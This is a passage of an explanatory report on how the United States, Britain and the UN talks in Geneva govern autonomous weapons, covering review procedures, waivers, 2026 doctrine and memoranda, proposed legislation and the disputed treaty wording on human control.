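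In the first review, the officials check the design and the plans. They must verify, for example, that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. In the second review, they look for evidence that the screen, tests and training work, that someone will monitor changes in the data the weapon receives, and that lawyers have completed their review.

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from this procedure:

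- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles, ships and aircraft against sudden or massed attacks;
- supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The two exemptions for defensive weapons apply only when the weapon selects equipment, not people, as its target. They make sense for a ship's gun that has seconds to stop a missile. But Patriot's automatic mode against ballistic missiles is also this kind of defence, and the 2003 shootings showed how badly its supervision can fail. An exempt weapon must still pass the tests and legal review, but no panel of senior officials examines whether its crew can really supervise it.

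The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need", but the separate requirements for testing and human judgment still apply. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) explains how Congress has gradually asked for more information about these decisions. The Pentagon must brief the congressional defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive and report every year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys. Since the 2026 defence act, it must also notify them within 30 days of granting a waiver, giving its reasons and the expected duration. Basumallik and colleagues recommend a further notice if a waiver lasts longer than expected, because a temporary exception could otherwise continue for years unnoticed.

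### New doctrine and an overdue update

In April 2026 the Pentagon approved new doctrine on how the armed forces choose targets, without announcing it. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV published its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes an expected shift from the current practice, in which a person initiates each action, to systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring". People would move from being in the loop to being on the loop. The doctrine also says that the speed of future war and the progress of adversaries "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

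The same document warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not provide them. An appendix stresses that automation does not replace human thinking and that commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war. The passage on autonomous systems, in a chapter about the future of targeting, is a forecast and does not authorise any particular weapon.

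The Pentagon responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. But Directive 3000.09 allows weapons that autonomously select and strike targets. The statement may be accurate for the AI the Pentagon uses now, but it matches the policy only if the critical decision is the decision to activate the weapon.

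On 5 June 2026, Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). It gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09 and required annual reviews after that. The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and its outcomes and take corrective action. It does not mention human judgment over the use of force, so it leaves open whether the updated directive will keep that phrase.

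Annual reviews could help the directive keep up with software that changes every few months, but the 90-day deadline left less time to study what a change might do. In a letter to the Pentagon, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether that was enough time to analyze the risks to American troops and asked how the new text would prevent friendly fire by autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system to cause an accident, since allies could respond by restricting American access to their bases or airspace.

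No report of a new directive had appeared by early December 2026, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text apparently remains in force. However, the Pentagon may have approved a new directive without telling the public, as it did with its targeting doctrine.

The memorandum also followed a dispute with Anthropic, whose AI models the Pentagon uses on its classified networks. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to allow their use for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that autonomous weapons may prove critical for national defence but that frontier AI is not yet reliable enough to power them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*. In the memorandum, the government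 maintains that no company should be able to withhold or disable a system on which troops depend. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk. An appeals court upheld the blacklisting, according to a headline on C4ISRNET's *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026), and by late October Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

### What the Senate committee wants to add

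Because a directive is easier to change than a law, the Senate Armed Services Committee proposes to write the Pentagon's review process into the annual defence act for 2027. Its bill keeps the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but specifies more of what this requires. Liang reports that operators would have to be able to supervise a system, receive adequate data about it, and intervene or end its operation. The system would need a fail-safe that allows manual control, and would have to keep records of the data and logic it used to select targets.

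On a plain reading, a drone without a radio could not meet these requirements, although the current directive does not expressly forbid such drones. The record-keeping rule would help investigators of attacks like those in Zaporizhzhia, but a machine-learned detector has no written "logic" to record.

The bill would also create a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses, and would forbid the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The committee does not oppose autonomous weapons, however, and urges the Pentagon to use the technology as much as it can.

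The House version is less specific. It gives the Pentagon a year to update its policy and requires procedures that identify who authorises, supervises and terminates the use of force. These procedures would make responsibility easier to assign, but a named supervisor may still lack the time or information to intervene. Basumallik and colleagues point out that the Senate version does not address the existing waiver. It is therefore unclear whether the deputy secretary could still set aside the reviews in an emergency.

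Neither version is law. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 in July, but the Senate did not take up its own. In mid-November, committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not pass it by 3 January 2027, both bills expire and work starts again under Democratic leadership. Jack Reed, whose proposal with Chris Coons supplied much of the Senate text, is in line to chair the Senate committee.

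### Britain's principles

The Ministry of Defence published five ethical principles for AI in June 2022, in a policy paper called *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. They are human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability.

Human-centricity requires the ministry to assess and consider the impact of AI-enabled systems on humans, "for a full range of effects both positive and negative", throughout a system's life. These humans include civilians and the targets of military action as well as British personnel. Despite its name, the principle is not a rule about human control. The ministry's use of the term is closer to the Red Cross's than to the engineers', but it does not lead to the Red Cross's conclusion. The paper accepts that there may be a strong ethical case for an AI system that produces better outcomes, which is compatible with Arkin's argument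 that machines could spare more civilians than soldiers do.

The responsibility principle requires clear human responsibility for AI-enabled systems and "clearly defined means by which human control is exercised throughout their lifecycles". The amount of control may vary with the system and its context. The person accountable for a system should accept that role only if they are satisfied that they can exercise control in proportion to the risks. This resembles Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition, which is also not met if nobody tells the commander about a known weakness.

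The other three principles set out what such a person needs. The relevant people must understand a system and its outputs well enough for their role. Those responsible must reduce the risk of unintended bias and harm, including harm that arises when a system learns or moves to a new setting. The ministry must be able to show that the system is reliable, robust and secure.

The paper adds that Britain opposes weapons that identify, select and attack targets without context-appropriate human involvement. People may be involved by designing the weapon, setting limits before its use or supervising it during use, so, as with "appropriate levels of human judgment", a person need not approve each attack.

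In November 2024 the ministry turned the principles into instructions for its staff in Joint Service Publication (JSP) 936, a directive on dependable AI. It covers the planning, development, testing, use, maintenance and disposal of AI. Project teams must assess ethical risks and keep managing them as the system changes. Each of the ministry's main organisations has a senior officer responsible for the proper use of AI, and riskier projects need approval at a higher level.

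The British rules are wider than the American directive because they also cover unarmed vehicles and software that recommends targets. A system like Maven would have to meet all five principles if the Ministry of Defence used it. The American directive has the advantage of covering every autonomous weapon, including one that runs on a few written rules. It is also clearer, because an American engineer can look up whether a weapon needs senior review, whereas much of the British procedure depends on how project staff rate the risk.

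### "Autonomous by default, human by exception"

Britain's 2025 defence review called for a Digital Targeting Web by 2027 to connect sensors, commanders and weapons across the armed forces. In the ministry's example, a sensor on a ship or in space might detect a threat that an aircraft, a drone or a cyber operation then stops. In 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism revealed slides that described the network as "autonomous by default, human by exception".

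A slogan on a slide does not replace policy, and its meaning depends on which steps it covers. If software passes a radar track from a ship to an aircraft by default, no person needs to approve the transfer. Automatic fire against incoming missiles could also satisfy the principles, because people may have no time to approve each shot. Letting the network select buildings or people to attack by default is different.

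When applied to such targets, the slogan reverses the order of reasoning in the 2022 paper. Context-appropriate involvement requires officials to consider the target, the surroundings and the available time before they decide what a person should do. If a network is autonomous by default, officials start from autonomy and need a reason to depart from it.

"Human by exception" depends on the software recognising the exceptions. Software that refers only doubtful cases to a person would let through errors it made with high confidence and outdated records like the one for the school in Minab.

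Britain's Ministry of Defence maintains that the country has no fully autonomous weapons and does not intend to develop them. But it has declined to adopt an official definition of such weapons, although a House of Lords committee recommended one in 2023. Without a definition, it is hard to tell whether the assurance rules out a network in which software performs most of the steps and a person intervenes only occasionally.

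### An armed vehicle under both sets of rules

The tracked gun vehicle has a learned detector that classifies passing vehicles. The gun fires automatically at any vehicle the detector labels as armoured, but only on a marked 200-metre stretch of road and for one hour. An operator watches by video and can stop the gun.

| Issue | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each shot | Not required | Not required |
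| Category | Autonomous, operator-supervised | No formal category; officials assess the risk and context |
| Approval of the system | Three senior officials, before development and again before fielding | At a level that depends on the ethical risk |
| Limits on time and area | The gun must respect the intended limits, or stop or consult the operator | Part of the means of control that officials must define |
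| People exposed to the gun | The design must account for risks to non-targets | Officials must assess effects on everyone, including the tank crews |
| Legal review | Required by Pentagon directives | Required by Article 36 of a 1977 treaty that Britain has joined |

The American category depends on the target. "Armoured vehicles" is a general class, so the operator has not selected a specific group. The Army would need senior review to convert a remotely operated version to fire by itself, even if the vehicle kept its remote-control mode.

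The vehicle's task could change the result. If it stood at the gate of an occupied American base and fired only at incoming drones, it would probably qualify for the exemption for defensive weapons, which does not cover firing at people. Britain has no equivalent list of exemptions. Its officials would probably find it easier to justify automatic fire against drones than against people, but they would still have to explain how people control the gun and who is responsible for it.

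Suppose the gun works well in summer and engineers retrain its detector for snow. The American directive requires tests of the changed software, and a new senior review if officials decide the change is substantial enough to fall outside the earlier approval. Under the British rules, the team would have to reconsider the risks and make sure operators understand the new version.

A commander who needs the gun within days could ask for an American waiver of the senior reviews, and Congress would learn of any waiver within a month. The Army would still have to find out whether the detector mistakes snow-covered lorries for tanks. The British principles also apply in urgent cases, though urgency may affect which risks officials will accept.

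Neither country specifies how much time the operator must have to stop the gun. In the earlier example, the operator had 55 seconds in clear weather and about eight in snow. If a patrol has just checked the road, an American official could decide that eight seconds allow an appropriate level of judgment, and a British official could call the same arrangement context-appropriate. But if a tank crew needs ten seconds to climb out with their hands up, the operator will have to decide before seeing them surrender.

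## The United Nations talks on autonomous weapons

American and British rules bind only the forces of those two countries. Governments have been discussing common rules for autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. In September 2026 their experts agreed on elements of an international instrument. In November the member states gave the experts two more years to develop it, but did not decide whether it will be legally binding.

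The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols ban or restrict particular weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Members decide by consensus, so one government can block a proposal that all the others support. This makes large military powers more willing to take part, but it lets them block any rule they oppose.

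### What the experts agreed

The Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) adopted its report on the night of 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. It worked from a draft that its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept revising. The group's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, sets out the draft clauses in detail, but the experts changed some of them before September.

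The December draft describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks. It does not mention AI, so rule-based weapons count too. A weapon still counts even if a person set its target parameters or it only destroys objects.

According to a United Nations transcript, the chair recorded the group's understanding of the final definition hours before the group adopted the report by consensus. The definition applies to a system based on what it can do, not what its makers intended. A weapon meets the definition if people name only a class of targets and the weapon finds the individual objects, but not if people pick a specific group of targets, such as a particular formation. The Pentagon's directive makes almost the same distinction. Under the directive, however, a weapon's category can depend on how its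 crew uses it, while on the chair's reading a gun with an automatic mode seems to meet the definition even when the crew fires it by remote control.

The December draft prohibits the use of autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. For other autonomous weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The table lists the draft's main measures and shows how they apply to the tracked gun vehicle.

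| Subject | Measure in the December 2025 draft | How the gun vehicle could meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Limit the types of target and attack only "military objects" | The gun fires only at vehicles that its detector labels as armoured |
| Duration, area and scale | Limit the time, the place and the number of engagements | One hour, 200 metres of road and, say, three engagements |
| Changes during use | Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission without a person | The software cannot extend the hour or add lorries to its targets |
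| Deactivation | Allow timely deactivation "and/or" have the weapon disable or destroy itself | The operator has a stop button, or a clock disarms the gun |
| Testing | Test the system, including in realistic simulations, and review significant modifications | Engineers test the detector in snow before a unit uses it in snow |
| Training | Teach operators and commanders what the system can and cannot do | The crew learns which lorries the detector mistakes for armour |
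| Accountability | Keep a responsible human chain of command and investigate incidents | A named commander activates the gun, and the army investigates if it hits a bus |

The draft gives no figures, so an army could set an area of 200 metres or 200 kilometres. The "and/or" in the clause on deactivation also means that a drone without a radio could comply by destroying itself after a set time, although nobody could call it off before then.

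### Learned software and target profiles

Only one measure in the December draft mentions machine learning. It is meant to stop a weapon from changing its own mission parameters through learning during use. It does not cover a detector with fixed weights, however badly engineers trained it. It might not cover every weapon that keeps learning either. If new training led a weapon to mistake combine harvesters for tanks, but its target list still read "tanks", a state could argue that the parameters had not changed.

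Other clauses apply to learned software without naming it. States should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon selects targets, which would include retraining a detector. They should also reduce unintended bias, including bias in data sets.

A July draft went further and asked for predictability, reliability, traceability and explainability. The final report contains none of these words, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), which blames Russia and the United States, among others, for weakening the text. The loss of "predictability" may matter least, because the ban on weapons with effects that users cannot anticipate imposes much the same requirement. That ban apparently survived, since Türkiye listed its paragraph on the last evening among those worded as duties. The loss of traceability matters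 more, because investigators have little evidence to examine when a drone leaves only wreckage.

The final report also drops references to design and development, the stage when engineers decide whether a weapon will have a stop button.

The ICRC proposed a clause on sensor-based target profiles that would ban autonomous weapons triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profiles otherwise represent people. The first criterion resembles the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the treaty that bans those mines. The ICRC is concerned about wounded and surrendering soldiers, and also fears that police forces and armed groups would acquire such weapons. It was still calling for this ban after the November conference.

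### The disputed words

Delegates spent much of the last week debating the order of three words, after the chair proposed replacing "human judgment and control" with "control and human judgment". The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of one drafting session, records Israel and Britain supporting the change. Israel argued that the old phrase could suggest continuous human control over a weapon. Pakistan replied that if the text calls only the judgment human, a reader might conclude that a machine can control itself. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement to the same session, Bonnie Docherty asked delegates to attach "human" to both nouns. Delegates apparently accepted the new order, because Türkiye used it in its statement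 on the final evening.

A more important dispute concerned when a person must be able to act. The chair's wording during that session allowed people to control a weapon directly or indirectly, provided they determined from its anticipated effects that its use would be lawful. Norway objected that, under this wording, a decision made before activation would always be enough. It wanted people to remain able to act on a new judgment if circumstances changed.

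Singapore considered a similar Irish proposal unworkable for air defence, where a person may have only seconds and could not intervene meaningfully. Norway answered that its wording did not demand constant control. Under that wording, if the law requires a judgment at some moment, someone must be able to apply it to the weapon then. Israel disliked the chair's wording for the opposite reason to Norway's. It might require a human determination for each use, and Israel says the law does not demand this.

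If a tank crew climbs out to surrender in front of the gun vehicle, the commander's assessment of the road an hour earlier might satisfy the chair's wording, but Norway's wording would require someone who could still stop the gun. A drone that searches for targets without a radio link would fail Norway's test whenever the scene changed in a way that required a new decision.

The United States had reportedly proposed the wording "good faith human judgment and care" in March. Pakistan's delegate explained that such wording is weak because a commander may take every possible care before launch and still have no means of stopping the weapon afterwards.

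States also disagreed about whether the measures in the table are mandatory. Israel and Canada saw them as tools to choose from according to the context. According to the United Nations transcript, the ICRC held that every autonomous weapon needs all of them, though the details will vary. Norway praised the chair's introductory sentence because it made the measures neither mandatory nor optional. That wording helps diplomats reach consensus, but it leaves unclear to engineers whether a weapon needs a particular measure, such as a stop button.

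That week, Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC wanted to restore a limit on the number of engagements, which the chair's revision no longer mentioned. Norway considered the limit a practical way to require new permission from the commander once a weapon had reached it. The ICRC also wanted to restore the rule restricting targets to objects that are military objectives by nature.

### Two more years

Support for negotiations grew quickly during 2026. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of campaign groups, counted just over 70 states in favour, including 66 members of the Convention. By early September there were 76, including 70 members, more than half of the Convention's membership.

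In October the First Committee of the UN General Assembly, which deals with disarmament, passed a resolution calling on the Convention's members to negotiate additional rules. The vote was 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, according to allAfrica (2026). The United States, Russia, Israel, Belarus and North Korea voted against it. The resolution could not override the consensus rule in Geneva, and states that voted for it did not necessarily support a binding treaty.

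The Convention's Review Conference met from 16 November and ended early on 21 November. NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026) reports that seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiations on a legally binding agreement. Some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", so the conference settled on "develop", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The experts will work on the instrument in 2027 and 2028 and then recommend its legal form. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026) quotes the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, as saying that the path to a binding instrument "is still open".

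The United States and Russia opposed a binding agreement, and Mother Jones reports that Israel also voiced opposition. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records that Russia had explained its position at a preparatory meeting in September. Russia accepts that human control helps to ensure compliance with the law, but wants each state to choose the form of that control. It sees no convincing case for new restrictions and thinks autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war. Israel also considers existing law sufficient.

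At the same September meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes into the experts' text at the last minute. It still wanted the revised text as the basis for a treaty, and warned that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes. Britain and China welcomed the text and asked for a new mandate that all members could accept.

A News reports that more than 95 countries expressed support for a treaty during the conference, according to the coalition Stop Killer Robots. The coalition wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that people cannot meaningfully control, and to restrict all others. It called the outcome a "watered-down mandate". The ICRC regretted that the conference had not ordered immediate negotiations on binding rules.

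### Would a binding treaty help?

A treaty could settle some of the arguments over meaning. Austria fears that without one, many different national interpretations will undermine the law. A ban on target profiles of people would leave much less room for interpretation than the American standard of "appropriate" human judgment, which leaves a great deal to the official who applies it. Engineers would know before starting work that the armed forces could not use a weapon with such profiles, and commanders would not have to guess whether its sensors could recognise a wounded soldier.

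Early rules may also restrain a weapon before armies come to depend on it. ICRC (2026) cites the protocol that banned blinding lasers before their use became widespread. This precedent is encouraging, but autonomy may be harder to restrict. A blinding laser is a distinct device that armies could give up fairly easily, whereas a software update can add autonomy to drones they already own. Both sides in Ukraine reportedly use drones that select their own targets.

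Opponents reply that humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks by any weapon, and they are right about the worst cases. But Norway and Israel disagreed about whether that law requires a person to reassess an attack after activation, so commanders can reach different conclusions under existing law.

Verification is a more serious problem because two outwardly identical drones may differ only in whether their software waits for approval, and an army could change that between an inspection and an attack. Inspectors would probably need source code and training data, but Türkiye insisted that the experts' report does not require states to share them. Hardware provides some evidence, since a drone with no radio cannot wait for approval. A treaty can work without inspectors, as the ban on blinding lasers does, but it then relies more on governments' restraint and fear of exposure.

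A state that obeys the rules may lose to one that cheats. In Ukraine, jamming and a shortage of soldiers already push armies towards autonomy. How much a treaty would weaken the states that obey it depends on what it bans. The ICRC's proposals would still permit supervised autonomous weapons against missiles, tanks and radars, so they would allow the air defences that Singapore is concerned about. A ban on targeting people would weaken Ukraine more. Governments may also abandon a treaty when they feel threatened. Le Poidevin reported for Reuters in March 2026 that European countries had recently withdrawn from the landmine ban over threats from Russia.

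In den Bosch warned in the same report that some countries might pursue a separate treaty if the Convention failed to agree, as states had done to ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. A separate treaty could be stricter because no opponent could block it, and it might discourage manufacturers and allies from supplying banned weapons. But it would not bind the United States, Russia or Israel unless they joined.

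### What the talks leave out

The definition covers only weapons that engage targets without human intervention. It includes the drone in Zaporizhzhia if investigators are right about how it operated. It does not include the missiles that struck the school in Minab, because people approved the target and launched the missiles. It also excludes Maven, surveillance cameras and unarmed supply robots, even when their software uses the same kind of detector as an autonomous weapon. SIPRI (2025) warned that states may be missing an opportunity to align the talks with wider discussions of military AI.

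The December draft asks states to reduce automation bias, but only for autonomous weapons. An analyst who approves hundreds of targets a day from a decision-support system is more exposed to that bias than someone who activates an autonomous gun once and walks away, yet the clause does not protect the people endangered by strikes on those targets.
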